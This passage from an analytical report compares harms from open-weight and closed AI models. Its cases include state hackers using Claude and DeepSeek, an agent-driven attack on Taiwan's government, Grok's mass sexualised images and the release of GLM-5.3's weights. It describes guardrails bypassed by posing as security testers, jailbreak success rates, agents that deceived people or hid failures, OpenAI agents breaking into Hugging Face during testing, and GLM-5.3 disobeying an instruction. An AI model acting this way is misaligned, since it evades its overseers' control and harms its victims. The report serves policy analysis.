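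Unit 42 learned all this through a mistake. The hacker told the AI agent to start a file server, and it shared the hacker's entire home folder instead of a separate one. Researchers could then read the settings, target lists and session logs stored there. These files covered both Chinese and Western tools, so the researchers could see activity that no single provider could see in full. The hacker had already deleted a list of other targets, so the full extent of the damage remains unknown.

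### The August reports

Two reports the following month covered larger operations but contain less evidence about the models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) summarises research by TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. TeamT5 found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. The firm said DeepSeek's models were popular because they performed well and users could customise them.

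TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether the groups ran DeepSeek themselves or used its API. Customisation suggests that they ran it themselves, but the word can mean anything from retraining a model to giving it new instructions. The OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists Claude Code and ChatGPT among the tools involved.

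The doubling followed the adoption of AI, but the groups may also have hired more people or received new orders around the same time. Even if AI caused the whole increase, the figure doesn't separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones.

In the other report, published on 12 August, the Israeli security company Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government that ran with little human direction. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) reports that over four days in early July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies.

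Some coverage attributed the attack to open-source models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* does so in its opening sentence, but later says that the hackers used two open-source frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. A framework is the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out the model's commands, and the same framework can work with an open model or a closed one. Dream could not determine which model the attackers used, so the case is not known to involve open weights.

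The attackers also had to describe the work as authorised security testing to get past a model's guardrails, much as the group using Claude Code had done. Someone running open weights could have used a version that others had already modified to remove the refusals. The pretext is therefore weak evidence that the attackers were using a hosted service, or at least an unaltered model.

TechRadar criticises Dream's report for giving no technical traces or confirmation from victims, and for contradicting itself about whether the attackers installed backdoors. Taiwan's digital ministry did, however, confirm that AI agents had broken into government systems. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, the ministry said the agents gave the attack a speed and scale human hackers would struggle to match. Dream discovered the operation through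 an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files.

Dream also stressed how much skilled preparation the system had needed, including carefully adjusting how the agents made decisions and worked together. A group of experts using a mediocre model might therefore do more damage than a beginner using an excellent one.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Where the model ran | Who noticed, and how soon | What a provider could stop | What evidence survived |
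|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code espionage, 2025 | Anthropic's service | Anthropic, an unknown time after the start | The accounts; Anthropic also warned victims | Anthropic's records of the group's requests |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | Anthropic's service, through stolen keys | Anthropic; the campaign ran for a month | Use of the keys, though not the spread of stolen data | Anthropic's records |
| Russian and Iranian propaganda, 2026 | OpenAI's service, through VPNs | OpenAI; Iranian articles had appeared since July 2025 | The ChatGPT accounts, though not the front organisation or the fake bylines | Chats, including reports to superiors |
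| Hacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek's own service for the automated attacks | Unit 42, after the agent exposed its files; OpenAI had already flagged a linked account | OpenAI closed that account; DeepSeek could have closed its own | The hacker's files, minus those already deleted |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups, 2026 | Unknown | TeamT5; timing unknown | Unknown | Not always enough to identify the model |
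| Attack on Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Dream, through the attackers' files; it published its findings in August | Unknown | Nearly 1,400 of the attackers' files, but not the model's identity |

None of these is a confirmed case of an attacker running open weights privately, so the reports are weaker evidence that published weights are already causing harm. They do not show that private use is rare, however, because it is the hardest kind to detect. An attacker who ran DeepSeek on private hardware and did not expose their files might never have appeared in the table.

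Hosted services probably attract attackers for the same reasons they attract other customers. Users don't need expensive hardware, and someone else keeps the service running. The hacker in Zhuhai could have downloaded DeepSeek's weights but apparently didn't. If providers of open models began to monitor their APIs carefully, they could catch attackers like this one without withdrawing any models. Some attackers would then move to private hardware, but they would have to pay for it and run the model themselves.

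### What monitoring missed

Anthropic and OpenAI found and removed serious attackers. They could also estimate how much work a model had done, tell the authorities and, in Anthropic's case, warn victims. These are considerable advantages over waiting for an attacker to expose a folder by mistake.

Neither company reliably caught people before they did harm. As with distillation, a request often looks suspicious only as part of a pattern, which takes time to appear. The group behind the 2025 espionage exploited this by splitting up its work, and the hacktivist by hiding among legitimate customers. To intervene sooner, providers would have to act on weaker evidence, and they would cut off more people like Hugging Face's investigators.

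Anthropic's September report suggests that propaganda may be easier to stop early, because the people behind it often plan a campaign and write its material with Claude before publishing anything. Anthropic shut down one network of about 70 fake news sites before it had built a real audience, though the network had already published at least 8,913 articles.

The same report describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. Anthropic's monitoring did not find the operation first. Anthropic identified it after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence. Claude had refused one of the operator's worst requests, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

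A provider can also see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see what happens to a propaganda campaign after it goes live, and it relies on journalists and other companies to find out. Outsiders in turn depend on the provider, which decides which cases to publish and how much of its logs to include.

Kang Lee argues that Chinese developers make this problem worse by not reporting criminal use of their models, which makes attacks harder to trace and stop. This complaint is more about disclosure than about weights, since DeepSeek could publish threat reports about its API and a closed developer could stop publishing them. But no developer can report on copies of a model that other people are running.

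Investigators may come to depend more on providers' records as AI makes attacks look alike. They have traditionally identified hacking groups partly by their tools and habits, but Anthropic now says technical sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, describes a Chinese espionage group that used AI to expand its collection of malware, and expects that grouping attacks by their characteristics could become much harder. Records that only a hosted service has, such as an account name, a payment or a careless status report, would then be more useful to investigators.

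### What happens after a ban

Someone who loses an account can try to open another. OpenAI wrote about a Russian propaganda operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI announced in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) that the operation had returned and was also using other companies' AI to make videos, and that it had banned accounts linked to the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another set of banned accounts, which promoted a supposed community of experts.

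People can also switch models, and many already use several at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly finding people who did this, and the 2026 report of the same name gives a Chinese influence operator as an example. The hacker in Zhuhai had set up Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax as well as DeepSeek, so losing any one of them would have been a small inconvenience.

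How much a ban hinders a hacker therefore depends roughly on how much better the banned model is than the best one they can still get. In 2025 the difference was probably significant. The espionage group used Claude even though Chinese models were available and Anthropic was likely to be watching, which suggests Claude was better for the job. As other models improve, the same ban will achieve less, even if Anthropic gets better at detection.

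Published weights also make a ban less effective. If DeepSeek closed an attacker's account, the attacker could keep using the same model on another company's servers or their own, without adjusting their software to a new model or accepting a weaker one. Someone banned from Claude has to find another way into Anthropic's service or switch to another model. Even Z.ai, which promotes open models as tools for defenders, acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

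Companies can make bans more effective by sharing information. Anthropic and OpenAI both pass on what they find, and Unit 42 shared its findings with OpenAI. Sharing works when an attacker moves from one cooperative provider to another. It works less well if the next provider ignores the warning, and it doesn't work if the attacker runs a model without a provider.

Victims and governments can still act when no provider is watching. An attack has to reach its victim over a network, where the victim may notice it, as Hugging Face did in July without knowing whose model was responsible. Governments can seize the servers and web domains that attackers use. Kang Lee gives the example of a contractor group that had worked for the Chinese state since 2018, whose domains the US Justice Department seized in August 2026. These measures can be used whether the model is open or closed, but they usually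 begin only once an attack is under way.

State-backed groups can most easily afford to run a strong open model privately, so they lose the least when a hosted service bans them. But the Chinese group in 2025 and the Russian-speaking spy in 2026 both used Claude, and Anthropic caught them.

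## Sexual images made without consent: Grok and downloadable image models

Around New Year 2026, people openly used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress strangers in images. They did this publicly on X, the social network xAI owned, whereas hackers and propagandists usually hide their activity from the company whose model they use. xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. Offenders also make sexual images with models that they download and alter, so both closed and open models have caused this harm.

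### How many images Grok produced

Users on X can ask Grok's account to alter a picture, and it replies with a public post. The company behind Grok opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photos.

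Grok posted over 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the preceding nine days. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report these counts in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, using data from an analytics company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to judge whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

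The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, gave a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images. It classified 12,995 images as sexualised in a random sample of 20,000 that Grok had made between 29 December and 8 January, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to all 4.6 million images from the period.

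The CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted any picture of a person in revealing clothing, such as swimwear. Neither estimate measures consent directly, and some of the images probably showed people who had asked for them or who did not exist.

The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on so few images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and errors in judging age from a picture would widen that range. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This claim is stronger than the method supports, because the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum and the CCDH's definition of a sexualised image is not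 a legal one.

The public posts were also only part of Grok's output. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse imagery, learned of sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok's separate app. Nobody outside the company could sample what users generated privately in the app.

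### The company's restrictions

Outsiders noticed the problem immediately. On 31 December, Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the part of Grok's output it was monitoring. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the network's history, without mentioning the images.

X first restricted the feature on 8 January, limiting image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but Virginia argues that this step did not stop users from making nonconsensual images and "simply made that generation profitable".

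On 14 January X went further, saying it would no longer let anyone use the account to produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikini pictures but still produced images for some similar requests. Neither restriction covered Grok's app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

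The company says it promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It calls sexual content involving minors abhorrent, and says it closes the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards and notifies the police.

### What regulators and courts have decided

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January, and several other governments opened investigations. The two largest European investigations were still open in early December.

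Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It soon found that the Act did not cover the model's developer. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that Ofcom could examine whether X had dealt with the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading on its network, but had limited power over illegal images that a standalone chatbot creates. In February and March Ofcom planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert.

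On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography, at least for now, after X fixed a fault in its age checks that had little to do with Grok. It has not issued even a provisional finding. If it finds a violation, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to have the site blocked.

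The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the network. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if the Commission does not enforce existing ones.

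Offlimits, a Dutch charity that works against online sexual abuse, got a binding order much sooner. It sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). On 26 March the Amsterdam District Court prohibited the companies from using Grok to undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. Jahangir describes the decision as the first European ruling of its kind against an AI image generator.

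According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the case, the court doubted that the companies' own measures worked. It therefore also barred X from offering Grok on the network while people could still use it to make illegal images. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million in total. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives.

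Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. It says Grok's published instructions were to assume good intent, with few limits on sexual content. The state also accuses X of misleading the public in January about how much it had fixed. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and any profits the companies made from the violations. No court has ruled on these claims.

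### Abuse imagery from downloadable models

The IWF publishes the most detailed figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Of the 2025 videos, 65% fell into the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the non-AI criminal videos the IWF saw that year.

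The IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The monthly average nearly tripled, though some of the increase may come from better detection.

Children are also reporting more suspected fakes of themselves. British under-18s can use a service called Report Remove to get sexual images of themselves taken down. According to *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, also from the IWF, the service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first six months of 2026, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025.

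None of these figures separates images made with open models from those made with closed ones. Some of the images may have come from Grok or another hosted service, so the totals do not measure the harm done by published weights.

The evidence that open models contribute is less direct. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) explains that people can fine-tune image models on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the same children again, and that this takes little skill or money. IWF analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums praise "uncensored" tools and the ability to adapt them. To fine-tune a closed model on a company's servers, an offender would need the company to accept the abuse photographs as training data, whereas someone with a downloaded model needs no one's permission. It is therefore reasonable to think that open models account for much of the customised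 material, though nobody has published a proportion.

Fine-tuning also limits how much misuse a responsible developer can prevent before release. Removing dangerous material from the training data has helped with text models, and an image model trained without any sexual content would probably be harder to misuse too. But offenders already have collections of abuse imagery, and they can fine-tune the model on these to add what the developer left out.

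After release, the developer cannot recall the copies on people's computers, even if hosting sites agree to remove theirs. Altered versions are separate files, so anyone who has one can share it without the original. Releasing a better-protected successor doesn't help, because the people who cause the harm have no reason to switch.

### Who can stop the images

A decision by X cut the number of images from Grok's account within days. Every request went through a service X controlled, so it did not need to find the millions of requests or identify the people behind them. No developer of an open image model could have done the same, which is a strong point in favour of closed weights.

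But X used this power only after more than a week of public abuse, and did not apply it to the app or website. It hardly needed logs or hidden monitoring to notice the abuse, because Grok was publishing the images on the company's own network. The delay suggests that the company lacked the will to act, which closed weights do not provide.

Regulators had a company they could fine and a product they could order off the market, but this has not made them quick. The Amsterdam court took less than three months, while Ofcom and the Commission have taken most of a year without reaching a decision. British law also assigns responsibility according to whether a company runs a social network, so Ofcom would have found it harder to act against a closed model offered only through its developer's website than against Grok on X.

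With open models, governments have to prosecute someone other than the developer. In February 2025 the British government proposed making it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for child sexual abuse. The ban now applies, and developing such a model can carry up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Prosecution is a realistic threat, since the National Crime Agency says British police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month for online child sexual abuse of all kinds. But police have to find offenders before they can enforce the ban, and they have to pursue them one at a time.

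Authorities can also act against services built on open models. Many people who want to undress someone in a photo would rather use an app than install a model, and an app has an operator, a payment provider and usually a web address. Closing the app may deter its less determined users, but the weights remain available, and another operator can use them to start a new app.

The IWF wants governments to make companies test and safeguard their models before release, whether or not the weights will be public. The developer of an open model has full control of it only before release. Grok shows that testing would be useful for closed models too, though a test of the model alone could have missed the danger of connecting it to a social network.

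### The audience that came with Grok

Tools for making sexual deepfakes existed long before Grok. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sexual deepfake forums, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023 and closed in 2025. Even by the more conservative estimate, Grok made more than 40 times as many sexualised images of women in nine days as the forum had videos. The comparison is rough, because a forum video can be far more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini, but the difference in scale is still large.

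Imran Ahmed, the CCDH's chief executive, attributes this to Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. Someone using a downloaded model has to set it up, produce the image and find somewhere to post it. On X, a short public request was enough to produce and post the image. The woman in it and people who knew her might then see it, which for many victims is a large part of the harm.

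An image from an open model may spread as widely as one from Grok once somebody posts it on a social network. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the network's problem with nonconsensual AI images extends well beyond Grok, and says X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into it. Grok's case differs because xAI generated the images and X distributed them, so the same owner could have prevented either step.

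Grok's total is larger than the one for open models mainly because it measures something different, so it isn't evidence that Grok did more harm. The CCDH estimated how many sexualised images of children Grok had produced, using a broad definition. The IWF counted images and videos that its analysts had found and judged to be realistic child sexual abuse, many of them extremely violent. The Grok case does show that a closed model can cause mass harm without any theft, hacking or leak.

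### Misuse or a product decision

In its statement, the company treats the case as third-party misuse. Users asked for the images, and those who knowingly sexualised a real person without consent are responsible. Some users also shared ways around Grok's limits, which is ordinary jailbreaking.

Virginia treats the Grok case as first-party risk, meaning risk from the developer's own conduct, and argues that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature." xAI chose to offer the editing tool to everyone, have Grok post the results publicly and permit more sexual content than its competitors did. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Musk's posts helped make the tool popular.

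Both descriptions are partly right, but the second explains more. The hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 had to disguise their work as security testing, whereas many of Grok's users asked openly and got what they wanted. On 8 January, X changed who could use the tool, and the number of images dropped even though the users were presumably much the same people as before. Users were responsible for the individual images, but the company's choices largely determined how many were made. Classifying the whole case as misuse in a risk comparison would therefore leave out its main cause.

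This does not mean that closed models are generally bad at preventing such images. Virginia itself argues that most major developers had built their products to refuse these requests, and several of those developers also keep their weights closed. Closed weights let them enforce those refusals, but also let xAI set a different policy for everybody on X.

Lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm from more ordinary use of a closed product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT encouraged and assisted him. Other families have since brought similar suits, some alleging that the chatbot reinforced a user's delusions. OpenAI denies liability in the Raine case, and has introduced parental controls and changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. If the allegations are true, many of the people harmed were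 ordinary customers, and screening for malicious users would not have protected them.

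## The release of GLM-5.3's weights

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because it expected other developers' models to acquire the same hacking skills and wanted to give defenders a head start. On 29 September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that such models had arrived. Anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for a month by then. It was a successor to GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that had helped Hugging Face investigate its break-in.

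The release of GLM-5.3's weights is a partial test of what happens when a model this good at hacking becomes freely available. The test is only partial because GLM-5.3 is not quite as capable as Mythos and defenders had nearly five months to prepare.

### Two weeks of safety work

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from further training on a much larger and more varied set of tasks. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), the surprise was how much better the model also became at exploiting them.

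Z.ai held back the weights while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. 杨 (2026) reports in *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* that the company wanted to limit the model's potential for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence. Selected security partners got early access, and Z.ai reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model from the first day, so the delay applied only to the weights.

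Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release. Concordia was not a neutral observer, because it had written a risk framework with Z.ai, but Z.ai did delay the release.

Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes a licence that allows people to run and fine-tune the model and sell services based on it. Organisations must undergo a safety review only if they have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model to outsiders. The review might catch a careless large cloud provider, but it won't stop criminals, who can ignore the licence.

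The hardware is more of an obstacle. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum at 217 GB, well beyond an ordinary laptop. But people can also rent access from a hosting company, and Z.ai's model card has since shown about 410,000 downloads in one month.

Z.ai had described three kinds of protection: software that screens requests, software that monitors the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the weights, and users can undo it. *Media Monitor* mentions a recent preprint that found no current method that withstands every kind of tampering. Two weeks of hardening could therefore protect Z.ai's own service but do little about people who downloaded the model. The delay was probably more useful as a warning, though two weeks is not much warning for anyone who maintains large software.

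### How good the model is at hacking

Z.ai published its own scores at the launch and compared them with those of Mythos 5, the stronger model that Anthropic had released to selected partners in June.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in source code and confirm that they are real | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into working attacks on hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
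| ExploitGym, two hours | Complete attack tasks, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same, with more time | 39 | 130 | 247 |

By these figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Finding flaws is also less useful to an attacker than a high score suggests. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that CyberGym's creators had to sort through 759 crashes by hand to confirm nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

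OpenAI's agents were taking the ExploitGym test when they broke into Hugging Face. Z.ai says it let its agents reach only a short list of approved websites. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), Reuters found no evidence that agents built on Chinese models had escaped their operators' control. It did count at least 20 studies in which such agents deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. Z.ai may have been more careful than OpenAI, or its models may have been less able to escape. An escape may also have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had attacked another company.

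Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, its model from April, and found the two much closer than Z.ai's comparison with Mythos 5 suggests. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%) (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Fasano and colleagues also tried simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards, which worked 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Its Mythos partners also don't have those safeguards. Other closed models do worse than Claude. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a non-profit, found hundreds of all-purpose jailbreaks for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's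 Grok 4.5, though both companies can still fix their models.

Irregular, the company that built the test environments in Anthropic's July accidents, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based partly on real incidents. In each one, the model had to choose a way in, carry out a series of interdependent steps, and recover when something failed. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a separate assessment, though the scenarios were not identical.

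Another of Irregular's experiments makes it harder to judge how skilled the model is. The researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. They then told it not to write out memorised code, and it repeatedly did so anyway. GLM-5.3 is not unusual in using memorised code, since Irregular had seen closed models do the same, but a high score at finding flaws in well-known software may overstate how well a model would do on code it has never seen. The model's failure to follow the instruction is also a warning to defenders, who would be giving it access to their own systems.

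### The Firefox experiment

The research group Epoch AI provided the most concrete demonstration. When Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, repairs a security flaw, the corrected code is public for a while before users receive the update. Anyone who understands the correction can work out what the flaw was and attack people who still have the old version. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to develop attacks from such corrections, using only information available when each version of Firefox came out.

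The model succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed another, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

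Ament and colleagues meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but they spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox research. Some of that money went toward building a realistic offline environment, which a real attacker might not need. They spent about as much on Google Chrome and failed to break into it. An attacker would also have to get people to visit the page.

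No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped the researchers. They had described the work as a security exercise, but their requests otherwise looked just like an attacker's. A hosted copy of GLM-5.3 therefore gave little more protection in this case than a downloaded one would have.

Closed models could already do similar work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and another eight from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code it could not see. Access to models like this changed in August. In the spring, people needed an invitation from Anthropic or had to guess the right web address.

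### How many months behind

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models as a capability lag, the time by which the best open models trail the best closed ones. They estimate it by comparing the open model's release date with that of the closed model that performed about as well.

In July, the UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, allowing five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to keep an attack going through dozens of steps, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. The institute has less confidence in the network result because it has fewer networks than tasks, and the networks contain no defenders. In 2025, it had found that open models lagged closed ones by six to ten months.

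Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 and other open models lag behind leading systems differ. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put GLM-5.2 about four months behind leading American systems in July and found the same lag for GLM-5.3 on 17 September. In October, Barry used an Epoch AI index of hacking ability to estimate a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, estimated a lag of about three months in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, but he compared general benchmark scores rather than hacking ability, and by then the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

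| Estimate | Open model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Its own hacking tests | About 4 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Its own hacking tests | About 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmark scores | About 3 months |

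The two estimates for GLM-5.3 probably differ because the model is near the front at finding flaws but further back at exploiting them, and the tests weight these skills differently. The estimated lag also depends on the closed model chosen for comparison. It was less than five months against Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. All these figures compare publicly known models, but the leading companies have stronger ones that they have not released.

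A model's general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored the same as GLM-5.3 on a widely used index of general intelligence, but when the American and British institutes tested K3 in July, it failed to run its own code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded in an average of 20. DeepLearning.AI concludes that open models may be less of a threat than the alarm about them suggests. That was a fair reading of K3's result, but the result covered only one strong open model, and within weeks Z.ai announced another with a much higher ExploitBench score.

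A lag helps defenders only if they can use the better models during that time and then fix what they find. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before models like GLM-5.3 arrived. But Glasswing began with about 40 organisations, and a volunteer who maintained a small but widely used program would not have been among them. Finding a flaw also protects users only once they install the fix, and the Firefox experiment illustrates how attackers can use every published fix to locate the flaw. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing updates faster, and they doubt that even the weekly updates of Firefox and Chrome are fast enough.

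### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

On 6 October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that fears about open models had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that had alarmed people in Mythos, and that its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. He also wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than in a sudden jump.

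Later that month, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". The best known were PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to security emergencies were under strain.

Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert largely stands by the earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it and to not being a security expert. "Fine" now seems to Lambert the wrong word for what is coming, which the post describes as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted a period of instability rather than a catastrophe.

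Lambert reviewed what people had predicted in April and found considerable variation. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe", a claim that is hard to prove wrong. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos". Lambert considered that forecast more reasonable, but noted that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

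The April claim has a weakness that predates October's events. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Glasswing's partners had spent months using Mythos to repair software. If Mythos had leaked in April, attackers would have had it before most of that work began. A quiet September is therefore consistent with Lambert's view that the danger was overstated, but Anthropic would also expect it if the head start had worked.

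### Reading the evidence from October

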